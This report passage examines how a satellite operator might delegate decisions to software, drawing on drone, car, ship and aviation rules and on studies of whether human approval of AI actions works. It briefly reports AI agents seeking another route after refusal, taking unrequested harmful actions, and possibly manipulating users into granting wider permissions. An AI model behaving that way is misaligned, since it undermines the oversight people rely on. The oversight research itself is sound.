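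In San Francisco in October 2023, a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, dragged a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path. The state suspended the permits for Cruise's entire driverless fleet, partly because it found that the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise later admitted filing a false report with federal investigators and agreed to pay a fine of 500,000 dollars. Because one company is responsible for every vehicle, a regulator that no longer trusts it has reason to stop the whole fleet, rather than take away one driver's licence. If Tarnside's regulator suspended automated manoeuvres across its fleet, Tarnside would need night staff it might no longer employ.

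### Ships: the master may work ashore

The IMO's older rules assume that a ship has a crew on board, as the preamble to its *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* acknowledges. The IMO's Maritime Safety Committee adopted this voluntary code for cargo ships in May 2026, and governments have been able to apply it since 1 July. The IMO plans to adopt a binding version by July 2030 and bring it into force in January 2032, according to MarineLink's *IMO Outlines Plans for Binding Rules for Autonomous Ships*.

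Under the IMO's MASS Code for autonomous ships, a human master is responsible for the ship at all times, even when software is steering. The master may work from a remote operations centre, but must be on board if anyone else is. *The IMO MASS Code, Flag-State Duties and the Architecture of Control*, by Neves da Luz, describes this as the same office in a different place. Several masters may take turns during a voyage, with only one in charge at a time. Before taking over, a master on shore needs enough time and information to understand the ship's situation.

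The master's decisions have changed much more. Software may draw up the voyage plan, but it can't use or change the plan until the master approves it. It may avoid a collision without approval, provided it follows the ordinary collision regulations and acts in good time and within safe limits. It must keep within a set distance of the planned route and alert the master if conditions force it further off. The code doesn't specify whether the software must wait for approval before going beyond that distance to avoid another ship. Waiting could cause a collision, so a satellite licence that divides decisions in the same way should state whether approval is needed.

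*IMO Adopts First-Ever Global Rules for Autonomous Ships* (Schuler, 2026) describes four levels of autonomy, from decision support to fully autonomous ships. The adopted text instead treats each function separately, so one ship may navigate by software while its crew fight fires by hand. The owner must submit a summary of which tasks fall to people and which to machines, in normal conditions and in emergencies. The summary accompanies the ship's safety certificate once the flag state, the country where the ship is registered, has approved it. This is close to a decision schedule, a table that lists each type of decision, who or what may take it, within which limits, and who is responsible for it.

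The certificate also comes with a list of the rules the ship is allowed not to follow, and the alternative arrangement for each. Tarnside could offer its regulator the same kind of list. It would show, for example, that the controller's duty to be present no longer applies at night, and what has replaced it.

The code requires a fallback state, which the ship enters when it can no longer operate within its limits. The owner must define and test this state beforehand, and entering it must not endanger other ships. Loss of contact with the shore can trigger it. The ship's records must be detailed enough to reconstruct its automated decisions, and the owner must keep them for at least 30 days and give them to investigators on request. In the imagined collision with Pellworth's weather satellite, nothing obliged Tarnside to keep such records or hand them over.

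The code keeps the master but doesn't determine civil or criminal liability, as Neves da Luz points out. Schuler lists the master's legal role and the duties of remote operators among the questions the IMO's earlier review left unresolved. The master could therefore be responsible for a ship's safe operation and still have a good defence in court if the software failed without warning.

There is little evidence yet on whether the arrangement works, because few crewless ships are in service, although trials are increasing (IMO, *New international framework will regulate ships*). Kei (2026) writes in *MASS Momentum* that the industry has moved from early ideas of fully unmanned ships towards supervised and remotely supported ones. Kei is an executive at ABS, which sets technical standards for ships and inspects them, so he has an interest in the subject but no obvious reason to play down autonomy.

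### The three designs compared

| | US drones (proposed) | British cars | German cars | Ships |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old rule | A certified pilot is responsible for each flight | The driver answers for the driving | The driver answers for the driving | The master commands from on board |
| New rule | The company appoints a supervisor and coordinators | A company answers for an authorised vehicle | A qualified person supervises the vehicle from elsewhere | The master may be ashore |
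| Who decides | Software, with a coordinator able to intervene | Software, until a user-in-charge takes over | Software, with a supervisor approving exceptions | Software, within a voyage plan the master has approved |
| Who answers | The company | The authorised or licensed company | The keeper, and the supervisor for their own duties | The master for safe operation, with liability unsettled |
| Status in late 2026 | Not final on 3 December | Full scheme planned for 2027 | In force since 2021 | Voluntary since July 2026 |

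The designs overlap in practice. A drone company would still have a named supervisor, and a ship's master still works within the owner's safety management system. They differ most when nobody is available. A drone company might be able to show that a flight needed no coordinator. A self-driving car in Germany has to wait at the roadside until a supervisor answers. A ship with no master, either on board or ashore, departs from the code.

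### Which design suits satellites

For satellites, the best starting point is to make the company responsible, because it already holds the licence. The regulator could delete the clause requiring a controller on duty and still have a company to hold responsible. It would also need a standard for judging the software, and the British test would work here too. Tarnside would break its licence if its software made a manoeuvre that would have been a breach if a competent controller had ordered it using the same data.

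The Cruise case exposed a weakness in holding only the company responsible. If the people who know about a fault have reason to hide it, the regulator may find out only after an accident. Tarnside's licence should therefore also name an accountable person who must report faults and has the authority to switch off automated manoeuvres. One person can do this for 200 satellites because the job doesn't involve reviewing each decision.

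The German design suits the exceptions, such as a manoeuvre that would use too much fuel or a conjunction with a crewed spacecraft. Suppose Tarnside's software handles 95 per cent of manoeuvres within its limits and refers the rest to a supervisor, who spends 30 minutes on each. At Starlink's rate of about 42 manoeuvres per satellite a year, 200 satellites would produce about one referral a day. A fleet of 10,000 would produce about 58 a day. Reviewing them would take 29 hours, slightly more than one person on duty round the clock could do. If staff checked every manoeuvre, the fleet would need 24 reviewers on duty at all times.

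These averages assume that referrals arrive evenly, but a solar storm can disturb many satellites' orbits at once, and a fault in the tracking data can affect the whole fleet in the same hour. The ship code covers such cases by classing any abnormal situation that involves more than one ship as an alarm. It also gives the example of a control centre approved to run one ship, whose approval may need to be reviewed when it takes on a second. A satellite licence could set the number of supervisors by fleet size and likewise require a new review when the fleet grows past a set number.

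Keeping the existing post but allowing it to be remote would help Tarnside less than it helps shipping. Flight controllers have always worked away from the satellite, and letting them work from home would still leave someone awake all night. Remote work could still help with the American rule on trained operators at earth stations. The ship code shows that a regulator can approve a remote post by certifying the place and the link as well as the person. *What IMO's MASS Code Means for Remote Control and Autonomy at Sea*, by DNV, which also sets standards for ships, describes the ship, the control centre, the data link and the staff at both ends as one system.

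### Which design suits launches

A launch is much more like a voyage. It is a single event with a plan that staff can study beforehand, and the rocket can stay on the pad until someone is ready to approve the launch. Keeping the mission director, and letting that person work remotely, is a small burden for a company that launches once a week. The ship code also divides the work much as current American launch rules do. Under the ship code, the master approves the voyage plan and software avoids collisions along the way, while under the launch rules, the mission director approves the launch and software may end the flight if the rocket breaks a limit.

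A company that launched several times a day would have more reason to want rules like those proposed for drones, under which a supervisor is responsible for the whole operation and nobody approves each flight. But the FAA's drone proposal would be a poor precedent for rockets. It limits drones to 1,320 pounds, including cargo, and 400 feet above the ground, and it would require a fuller review before the FAA issued a certificate for larger, faster or more numerous drones. A rocket can do far more damage, so the same reasoning favours keeping a person who can refuse a launch.

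### Where the comparison fails

The main difficulty is that a satellite can't stop. These rules all rely on the machine being able to wait for a person in reasonable safety. A car can pull over, a drone can land, and a ship can usually slow down or anchor. A satellite in low orbit that has entered its safe state keeps travelling at more than seven kilometres a second along a path that other objects may cross. It may also be unable to manoeuvre until staff have dealt with the fault.

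Tarnside therefore can't write "stop and ask" into its procedure. It has to choose a default for each decision the supervisor doesn't make in time, and the default will sometimes be to move. This choice doesn't arise under the German Act because stopping a car is nearly always the safer option. For a conjunction, the best default might be the smallest manoeuvre that has already passed screening and brings the risk below the threshold.

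Tarnside also can't take control whenever it wants. Under the ship code, staff should be ready at all times to take over from the software, with an override that works immediately. Tarnside is in contact with each satellite for a total of 48 minutes a day, about three per cent of the time. To meet the shipping standard, it would have to pay for a relay service through other satellites or limit what the software may do between contacts to actions that staff have already screened.

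Cars and ships also share their surroundings with others who follow the same rules. The collision regulations at sea set out which of two ships should give way, so the code can require software to obey them. Orbit has no right of way, so a regulator that delegates avoidance manoeuvres has to write the limits itself or rely on agreements between operators. The British test of a careful and competent driver rests on a century of court decisions about driving. A regulator that judged software against a competent flight controller would have few cases to compare it with.

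Tarnside's satellites carry no passengers and rarely put anyone in immediate danger, so a regulator can let software make a mistake with one of them with much less harm than with a taxi. The ship code allows provisional certificates for a limited area and period while tests continue. A space regulator could similarly certify ten of Tarnside's satellites for six months, and would learn more from their logs than from the experience of the drone, car or ship industry.

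## Choosing which decisions AI may take alone

Tarnside has to sort the twelve decisions in its inventory into three classes: those it delegates to software, those that need a person's approval, and those it reserves for a person. An approver starts from the software's answer. For a reserved decision, software may supply only facts and options, and the person has to work out the answer.

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), describes how Dayos, a company that automates business software, sorted its own IT requests before letting an AI agent handle them. Dayos scored each type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles 60 per cent of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer. For another 30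 per cent, such as failed connections between systems, an engineer must approve the agent's proposed fix. The agent doesn't handle the remaining 10 per cent, which include security changes. The framework gives no error rates, so the case doesn't show whether Dayos drew its lines in the right places.

Besides Dayos's three questions, Tarnside has to ask how its decisions affect other operators and what the law requires. These extra questions matter less for a password reset, because a mistake harms almost nobody outside the company and no licence specifies who must do it.

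### Six tests for each decision

The legal test comes first because it can override the others. If a licence requires a person to make a decision, Tarnside can't delegate it to AI until the regulator changes the licence, however good the software is.

The next test compares the time available for a decision with the time a person needs to answer at the worst hour of the week. ECSS (2025), a European standard for operating spacecraft, similarly has designers set a number of hours for each mission, and the spacecraft must never need a faster response than that from the ground. Tarnside could choose eight hours, the response time that the EU's draft Space Act sets for contact points for spacecraft in low orbit. It would then have to let the software make any decision that allows less time, or settle in advance what happens if nobody answers. It could also ask for approval earlier. A flight director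 could approve three possible manoeuvres in the afternoon and let the software choose among them at night, using newer tracking data.

The third test is the size of the possible loss, including losses from repeated mistakes. A controller who misreads a warning usually makes one bad decision, while software with the same flaw could repeat the mistake for dozens of satellites in quick succession. Tarnside can reduce the possible loss without involving a person by limiting how many satellites the software may move in an hour.

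It can be hard to judge whether an action is reversible. IMDA notes that a change may be difficult to undo if it creates obligations, as a sale does. If Tarnside's software claims responsibility for a conjunction, it can delete the entry a minute later, but the other operator may already have cancelled its own manoeuvre. Designers can make some actions easier to stop. ECSS requires at least two separate commands for mission-critical functions, for example one to arm a device and one to fire it, which leaves time for a check between them.

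The fifth test is the effect on outsiders. Tarnside's satellites are worth about $2 million each and Pellworth's weather satellite is worth $40 million, so a company that counts only its own losses will delegate too much to AI. Outsiders also haven't agreed to Tarnside's limits and can't read its logs.

The last test is whether anyone can check the software's choice before it takes effect. For an avoidance manoeuvre, a second program can recalculate the collision risk along the new path. The satellite's survival is much weaker evidence, because at a risk of 1 in 10,000 nearly every satellite that didn't move would have survived too. A change to the collision-risk threshold is harder still to check, because it might take decades of flying to show whether the new figure was too high. If nobody can check a choice beforehand, having a person approve it adds little, so Tarnside should give the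 software a narrower task or reserve the decision for a person.

The tests conflict when a decision is urgent, irreversible and dangerous to others, as an avoidance manoeuvre near a crewed space station could be. Tarnside then has to get the approval in advance or set a default.

### What the law reserves to a person

Many of the best-known laws that reserve decisions for people protect individuals from automated decisions about them. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An automatic refusal of credit is the usual example. The article makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. A company that relies on a contract or consent must still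 let the person obtain human intervention and contest the decision.

Guidance from the EU's data protection authorities says a decision can still be "solely" automated if a human signs it, unless that reviewer has the authority and competence to change it. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that SCHUFA, a German credit agency that scores people for lenders, makes an automated decision when it produces a score that a lender relies on heavily. A company that adds a signature after its software has in effect decided may therefore still be breaking the law.

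The EU's 2024 directive on platform work is stricter about dismissal. It requires a human to take any decision to restrict, suspend or end the account or contract of someone who works through a digital platform, such as a delivery app. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law. Other governments have been less willing to reserve decisions for humans. California's legislature passed a bill in 2025 that would have barred employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers, but the governor vetoed it. The United Kingdom relaxed its version of Article 22 the same year, but kept tighter limits on decisions that use sensitive data such as health records.

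None of Tarnside's twelve decisions is about an individual. But if the software that logs manoeuvres also rated the flight controllers, and managers used the ratings to choose whom to dismiss, Tarnside would have to add another decision to its inventory. For the satellites, the requirements that reserve decisions for humans come from space and radio licences.

### What the published scales leave out

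Several published scales grade how much a machine does by itself. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology proposed the best-known one, which has ten levels, in a 1978 report on remotely controlled undersea vehicles. At level 1, the person makes the decision and the computer only carries it out. At levels 2 to 4, the computer offers options or recommends one. At level 5, it acts only if the person approves, and at level 6, it acts unless the person stops it in time. From level 7 upwards, it acts alone, and the levels differ mainly in whether it tells the person what it did.

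The step from level 5 to level 6 is the most useful for a drafter, because it separates approval from a veto. But the scale gives one grade to a job that may have several parts. Sheridan and two colleagues corrected this in 2000 by grading four stages separately: gathering information, analysing it, deciding and acting. Neither version covers how much harm a mistake could do, who else it affects or who answers for it.

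ECSS has four levels, which describe where the work happens:

| Level | What the spacecraft does |
|---|---|
| E1 | Follows real-time control from the ground, with a limited ability to protect itself |
| E2 | Carries out a schedule of commands that the ground prepared |
| E3 | Responds to events on board |
| E4 | Revises its own plan to meet a goal |

These levels don't distinguish between people and software on the ground. Tarnside's satellites now store commands that a controller has sent, so they are at E2. They would still be at E2 if software in the control centre chose the manoeuvres and sent the commands, with no person deciding. The standard also requires recovery from safe mode to be "under ground control", and software on the ground could arguably satisfy that too. A licence that specified level E2 would therefore not require a person to decide. ECSS also says that each mission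 has to adapt the standard to its own needs, so a licence that only cited the standard would settle little.

The standard's individual requirements are more useful than its levels. The ground must be able to switch each autonomous function on or off separately. In normal operation, a function the ground has switched off must stay off until the ground switches it back on. The spacecraft must also report every significant action it takes by itself.

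IMDA's four levels describe what the person does. At the lowest, the agent proposes and a person approves every action. At the second, they work together and the agent asks before significant steps. At the third, it asks only at critical steps or when something fails. At the highest, a person observes and may audit the work afterwards. IMDA also recommends requiring a person's approval for unusual behaviour, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median. Tarnside could require approval for a manoeuvre that uses twice the usual fuel.

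The framework is mainly about agents built on generative AI models. Its list of risk factors includes reversibility but not the harm that delay can cause. It suggests denying an action by default when the human supervisor can't be reached. That is sensible for a payment, but a satellite may be hit if it is denied permission to move out of the way.

Tarnside's plan for the night shift would rate about 7 out of 10 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, E2 on the European scale and the highest level on IMDA's. A licence should therefore describe the decision rather than rely on any of these grades.

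### When the machine outranks the controller

All three scales give a lower grade for more human control. Aviation has a rule that puts the machine's instruction above the human controller's, and an accident in 2002 showed why.

On the night of 1 July, a Russian Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft were flying at the same altitude over southern Germany, under the control of a centre in Zurich. BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by the German accident investigators, describes the conditions at the centre that night. Two controllers were on shift, but one had gone to rest, a practice managers had tolerated for years. The other was handling three aircraft from two workstations. Maintenance work had disabled the visual warning of conflicts on his radar and the direct telephone lines to neighbouring centres. A controller in Karlsruhe saw the danger and tried to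 call him but couldn't get through.

Forty-three seconds before the collision, the Zurich controller noticed the conflict and told the Tupolev to descend. Seven seconds later, the collision-avoidance systems (TCAS) on the two aircraft instructed the Boeing to descend and the Tupolev to climb. The Boeing's captain obeyed. The Tupolev's crew had already begun to descend and continued, although the co-pilot questioned the decision twice. The aircraft collided near Überlingen, killing all 71 people on board.

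The aircraft collided because the Boeing's crew followed its collision-avoidance system, TCAS, while the Tupolev's crew followed the controller. If both crews had followed TCAS, one aircraft would have climbed and the other descended. Had they both followed the controller, the Boeing would have stayed level while the Tupolev passed below it, though perhaps too late for a safe distance. The rules allowed the crews to follow different sources. The BFU found the international and national rules on TCAS incomplete and partly contradictory, and the Tupolev's operations manual gave air traffic control the highest priority.

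Three months after the accident, the BFU recommended that international rules require pilots to follow a TCAS instruction even if a controller contradicts it. In Britain, the CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)* now requires pilots to respond at once, even if the controller has told them to do something else, unless obeying would endanger the aircraft. Until TCAS issues an instruction, the controller has priority. *ACAS Bulletin 22*, a safety notice for pilots, explains that a pilot who has received only a warning of nearby traffic must still follow the controller.

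The machine has priority because it has better information in the last seconds. The systems on the two aircraft coordinate their instructions, and a controller who can't see those instructions may contradict one of them. At Überlingen the Boeing's crew reported their descent by radio, but the controller missed the message because other transmissions overlapped it. RASG-PA's *Use of TCAS*, advice from an aviation safety group for the Americas, adds that the system works independently of air traffic control's ground equipment. The faults in Zurich therefore didn't affect it.

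Pilots still don't always follow TCAS. Learmount reports a later incident in which the pilot of a Boeing 767 followed a controller's instruction to climb instead of a TCAS instruction to descend. The other aircraft was also climbing, and the two passed 400 feet apart vertically. In 2015, EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, reviewed 90 cases in which aircraft had come too close. Seven were in the most serious class, and in two of those a pilot had not followed TCAS.

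Tarnside needs a similar rule for the period after its software has claimed a conjunction and posted a path. The other operator will rely on that path, so a director who wakes up and orders a different manoeuvre could cause the collision. The rule could forbid such an order unless the latest data show that the posted manoeuvre would increase the risk. But TCAS is weak evidence for trusting AI in general. It solves one narrow problem with logic that engineers specified in advance, and a pilot still flies the aircraft and may refuse to follow it.

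### What an approval is worth

An approval is worth having if it prevents more loss than it costs. It pays when

error rate × share of errors the reviewer catches × loss > expected cost of delay + cost of review

Suppose Tarnside's software proposes to install an update on all 200 satellites, and one update in 1,000 contains a fault that would permanently disable one satellite in eight. A faulty update would then disable 25 satellites, a loss of 50 million dollars, so the expected loss from each unreviewed update is 50,000 dollars. A reviewer who catches 30 per cent of faulty updates saves 15,000 dollars on average, and one who catches 5 per cent saves 2,500. If waiting for the reviewer costs 5,000 dollars, only the first reviewer is worth having.

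Reviewers also refuse sound proposals. Suppose the reviewer wrongly refuses two updates in 100, each of those refusals costs 100,000 dollars because an old problem is not fixed, and each review takes ten hours at 100 dollars an hour.

| Dollars per update | Reviewer catches 30% | Reviewer catches 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss prevented | 15,000 | 2,500 |
| Delay | −5,000 | −5,000 |
| Reviewer's time | −1,000 | −1,000 |
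| Wrongful refusals | −2,000 | −2,000 |
| Net value | 7,000 | −5,500 |

On these figures, the reviewer has to catch at least 16 per cent of the errors for approval to be worthwhile. Whether real reviewers catch that many has to be measured, and they may catch fewer than their employers expect.

Reducing the possible loss can be worth more than reviewing the decision. Tarnside could install the update on ten satellites, wait a week and continue only if all ten still work. If the fault strikes satellites at random, the trial would miss it about 26 per cent of the time (seven-eighths to the tenth power). The trial would cut the expected loss from 50,000 dollars to about 15,000, saving 35,000, more than twice as much as the better reviewer. It would be the better choice unless the week's delay cost more than about 28,000 dollars. It would not catch a fault that appeared only after several months.

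Tarnside can have both, because a person can review the update during the trial without adding any delay. The better reviewer would catch 30 per cent of the faults the trial missed. Catching them would be worth about 3,750 dollars, while wrongful refusals and the reviewer's time would cost 3,000. The two amounts are close enough that the decision depends on how good the reviewer is.

The answer is clearer for a single avoidance manoeuvre. Suppose the software chooses badly once in 1,000 manoeuvres, and a bad choice has a 1 in 1,000 chance of destroying both Tarnside's satellite and one like Pellworth's. The expected loss is 42 dollars per manoeuvre, so a half-hour review costing 50 dollars would not be worth paying for, even if the reviewer were perfect. If Tarnside counted only its own satellite, the expected loss would be 2 dollars.

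At Starlink's rate, Tarnside's fleet would make about 8,400 manoeuvres a year, with a combined expected loss of about 350,000 dollars. If many of the bad choices came from the same setting, finding and correcting it would prevent far more loss than looking at each manoeuvre. This is a good reason for people to review the settings carefully and leave the individual manoeuvres to the software.

The error rate is the weakest number in these sums. Tarnside can estimate it for common decisions by comparing the software's proposals with what its controllers did, but it won't have seen enough rare failures to know whether the figure is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000. The formula also assumes that a reviewer can see errors that the software missed. If both rely on the same faulty tracking data, the reviewer may catch none. Finally, the formula puts a price on every loss, which few people would accept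 as the only test when a decision could kill someone.

### Approve every act, set limits, or pay for results

Many people would want a human to approve every consequential act, whatever result the formula gives. The best argument for this is that limits cover only the situations that the people who wrote them thought of. A controller who knows that a rocket released a dozen uncatalogued satellites yesterday can stop a manoeuvre that the rules allow. People under the path of a falling satellite may also reasonably want a human to have weighed the risk to them, even if software would have chosen the same patch of ocean. And staff who stop making decisions forget how to make them, a problem IMDA describes as lost "tradecraft".

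The usual objection to requiring human approval is that there are too many decisions to review. IMDA itself says that continuous human oversight of every agent workflow becomes impractical at scale. Supporters of approval can answer that operators shouldn't run fleets too big to supervise, and that the wages of 124 reviewers are an ordinary cost of running 10,000 satellites. That is a reasonable answer, but it doesn't help when a manoeuvre is due in an hour, and it assumes that the reviewers catch enough errors to justify the delay.

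Supporters of delegation within limits want people to set the boundaries and software to act inside them. The Space Review's *Space autonomy needs an authority architecture before 2027* argues for this in military operations when human approval is physically impossible. The satellite would act within set thresholds and record each decision, and commanders would audit the record once communications returned. The article exaggerates when it blames a "massive" light-time delay, because a radio signal takes about 0.12 seconds to reach geosynchronous orbit. Most of the delay comes from the chain of command, jamming and gaps in contact. A company can change its own chain of command, so it should try that before claiming that approval is impossible.

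IMDA describes how Terminal 3, a data privacy company, limits the agent that runs its monthly payroll. Before each run, the human resources director issues an authorisation that lists the records the agent may read and caps the total payment. Tarnside could similarly give its software a monthly fuel allowance, and the software's authority would lapse unless somebody renewed it.

The main weakness of limits is that companies tend to relax them. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, recommend giving an AI system only the permissions its task needs, and weighing the benefits of reduced oversight against the risks. They also expect growing economic pressure to give AI systems wider permissions in more important settings. Each relaxation may look harmless by itself. One operator's limits also can't prevent the problem Bernal Allende warns about,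 in which autonomous systems interact badly while each behaves as designed.

The third view is that the law should not distinguish between human and AI decisions. If Tarnside must pay for any harm its satellites cause, it has good reason to find the cheapest safe mixture of staff and software, and it knows its own operations better than a regulator does. This rule would also avoid token approvals, because a signature would not protect the company from a claim. The Liability Convention already takes this approach to damage on the ground, and British law does something similar for self-driving cars.

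Liability for results works well only if the victim can identify the responsible company and the company can pay. Tarnside's whole fleet is worth 400 million dollars, and a collision that scattered debris through a crowded band of orbits could cost others far more. Some of the damage would come decades later, from fragments that nobody could trace. A defendant who can't cover the harm, whom economists call "judgment-proof", has too little reason to be careful. Insurance helps only up to the policy's limit, and payment comes too late for anyone who has been killed.

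Delegation within limits suits most of Tarnside's decisions, because they are frequent, usually urgent and can be checked by calculation. Human approval is worthwhile for the few that can wait days or weeks and can't be undone. Liability for results is necessary in every case because it gives Tarnside a reason to set the limits properly, but relying on it alone in orbit would be reckless.

### Tarnside's twelve decisions, sorted

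| Decision | Class | Main reason | Limit or default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point the satellite and take an image | Delegated | The loss is small and another pass will follow | Only targets that the licence and contract allow |
| Choose which images to send down first | Delegated | The loss is small and staff can check later | Never overwrite an image the customer hasn't received |
| Enter a safe state after a fault | Delegated | The satellite may have only seconds | A person approves the return to normal work |
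| Stop transmitting because of radio interference | Delegated | Minutes matter and restarting is easy | A person can also stop it, and approves the restart |
| Make a small routine orbit correction | Delegated | Screening can check it beforehand | A maximum size, and a day's notice to other operators |
| Make an avoidance manoeuvre | Delegated | A second program can check it, and delay may be dangerous | Approval if it uses unusual amounts of fuel or involves a crewed spacecraft; if nobody answers, the smallest manoeuvre that has passed screening |
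| Accept or refuse responsibility for moving | Delegated | The other operator needs a prompt answer | Accept only with a screened manoeuvre ready; refuse only for listed reasons |
| Publish a new predicted path | Delegated | Delay harms other operators | Publish every planned change before the satellite moves |
| Change the collision-risk threshold | Reserved | It affects thousands of later manoeuvres, and results take years to appear | The old threshold stays in force |
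| Install a software update | Approval | A fault could disable much of the fleet, and there is time to review it | Trial on ten satellites first; no update without approval |
| Retire a satellite | Approval | Staff can't reverse it for long, but usually have months | If a part is failing and nobody answers within a day, begin the descent |
| Choose where a satellite re-enters | Reserved | It can endanger people and can't be undone | Use the last target that staff chose |

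The table shows what Tarnside should ask for. Its licence still requires a controller on duty during manoeuvres, so the company can't use the new arrangement for orbit corrections or avoidance manoeuvres on an unstaffed night shift until the regulator agrees.

How to classify re-entry is debatable. Software will probably calculate the risk better than staff can, which suggests that approval would be enough. But the calculation can leave a choice between two groups of people, for example a slightly higher risk to a shipping lane or a slightly lower one to a populated island, and somebody who can be questioned afterwards should make that choice.

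Refusing responsibility for a conjunction is also a borderline case. A mistaken refusal could leave both satellites on a collision course, each waiting for the other to move. The software should therefore refuse alone only for listed reasons that it can confirm from its own data, such as a broken thruster or too little time before the next contact. Any other refusal should go to a person, and if nobody answers, the software should accept responsibility when it has a safe manoeuvre.

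The inventory left out the decision to widen the software's authority, which Tarnside should reserve for a named person. Stix and colleagues warn that a future, highly advanced AI system might manipulate poorly informed users into giving it more permissions. A more ordinary danger with Tarnside's present software is that it could request approval every time it reached its fuel limit, until a tired manager raised the limit to stop the messages. The same person should decide when to restore an automated function that staff have switched off, because the European standard requires only that "ground" restore it, and at Tarnside that may soon mean another program.

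## Testing whether human approval works

Tarnside plans to keep requiring a person's approval for software updates, satellite retirements and unusual manoeuvres. Approval is worth requiring only if the person catches enough of the software's mistakes, and Tarnside doesn't know how many its staff catch. Its log doesn't show this, because it records the same signature whether the approval was careful or careless.

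### How an approval becomes a formality

If the software is right 999 times in 1,000, a reviewer who approves everything unread is right just as often and finishes sooner than one who reads each request. It may take years for a fault to get through and expose the difference. A reviewer who refuses an update, however, has to explain the delay immediately to a manager who wants it installed.

Psychologists call people's tendency to rely too much on a machine automation bias. According to *Trusting the Tool* (2026), it leads people to follow wrong advice and to miss problems that the machine didn't flag. Tarnside's flight director could make both mistakes, by approving a bad manoeuvre and by assuming that there were no dangerous conjunctions on a night without alerts.

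The best recent data come from coding agents, which write and run programs on a developer's computer and ask permission before certain commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97 per cent of these requests. An earlier Anthropic figure, cited in Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion*, was 93 per cent. A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because most of the commands are probably routine and deserve approval. But users reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code proposes. Developers can judge a plan more easily than a single command, although they probably reject some plans because they prefer another approach, not because they spotted a danger.

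Many requests also leave out what the reviewer needs to know. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and user review played a part in 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the request was uninformative. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but the script can contain any code. Most approval requests in commercial products show only the raw command on a single line, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). A Tarnside request that gave only a satellite's number and a thruster time would be just as hard to judge.

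Many users eventually stop wanting to approve each action. New users of Claude Code let it run without any approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, and by about 750 sessions the share is over 40 per cent, Resilient Cyber reports. Experienced users may instead supervise the agent by interrupting it. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes them as doing so more often, though The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, on the same Anthropic study, describes the increase as slight. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), only 20 per cent of developers logged or audited what their agents did.

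A long run of approvals is poor evidence that software deserves more authority. It may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust, according to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026). AI agents also look for another route after a refusal, which can make refusing seem pointless. Tarnside shouldn't widen its software's limits merely because the night director has approved the last 500 proposals.

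### Why critics distrusted approval rules

Ben Green, who studies algorithms in government, published the best-known criticism of these rules in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021, revised 2022). He surveyed 41 policies, found that they assumed people could oversee algorithms effectively, and concluded from the evidence that people mostly can't. He argued that the policies also did harm, because having a human reviewer made faulty algorithms look safe enough to adopt and let the agency and the supplier blame the front-line employee when something went wrong. Green proposed that an agency should have to produce evidence that its form of oversight works before it adopts an algorithm. Hindi (2025), in *Green*, a University of Michigan news item, quotes him as saying that overseers are often on a tight schedule with many cases to review.

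Madeleine Elish (2019) had already named this misplaced blame in *Moral Crumple Zones*. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, a person acting as a moral crumple zone absorbs the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the technology's reputation. Memex, a newspaper columnist's blog, links the term to the operators of Three Mile Island, the American nuclear plant that partly melted down in 1979. The controller on duty during the Überlingen collision was in a similar position.

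Tarnside's flight director could easily become a moral crumple zone. If she approves a manoeuvre on her phone at 03:05 and the satellite is lost, the log contains her name but not those of the people who designed the request, set its deadline or chose to wake her. Measuring how often reviewers miss errors would help her, because it is hard to call her negligent for missing an error that most of her colleagues also miss.

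### What newer experiments found

Experiments since Green's paper support his warning, but they also show that people catch many errors under some conditions.

The worst result for human review comes from Anthropic, which hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Once in each session, a permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the testers refused it only 143 times, or 13.6 per cent. They refused about 17 per cent of these commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automated check, a separate AI classifier, blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

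Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was replacing manual approval with the automated check, so it had an interest in the result. The testers were also working on somebody else's project, where a mistake would not harm them. Anthropic reports a similar pattern in real use. Among sessions that its safety system had flagged, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent of those with the automated check. This evidence is weaker because users chose their own mode and an AI model graded the harm. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

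The same figures show that a person may add little to an automated check. The check missed 116 of the dangerous commands, and the testers caught six of those, about 5 per cent. If Tarnside has a second program recalculate each manoeuvre, it should measure how often the director catches errors that the program missed, since her catch rate without the program could make her approval look more valuable than it is.

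Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, found that reviewers did much better. He asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant that took 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked. The 34 who had to decide on every action blocked 59.6 per cent of the unrequested ones and allowed 94.1 per cent of the necessary ones. They spent 142 seconds in total, about eight per decision. They also distinguished between actions, as 21 per cent approved a public post that the user was travelling and 88 per cent approved a call to the airport. Some may have wanted the call, so the true error rate is probably lower than Yan's figures imply.

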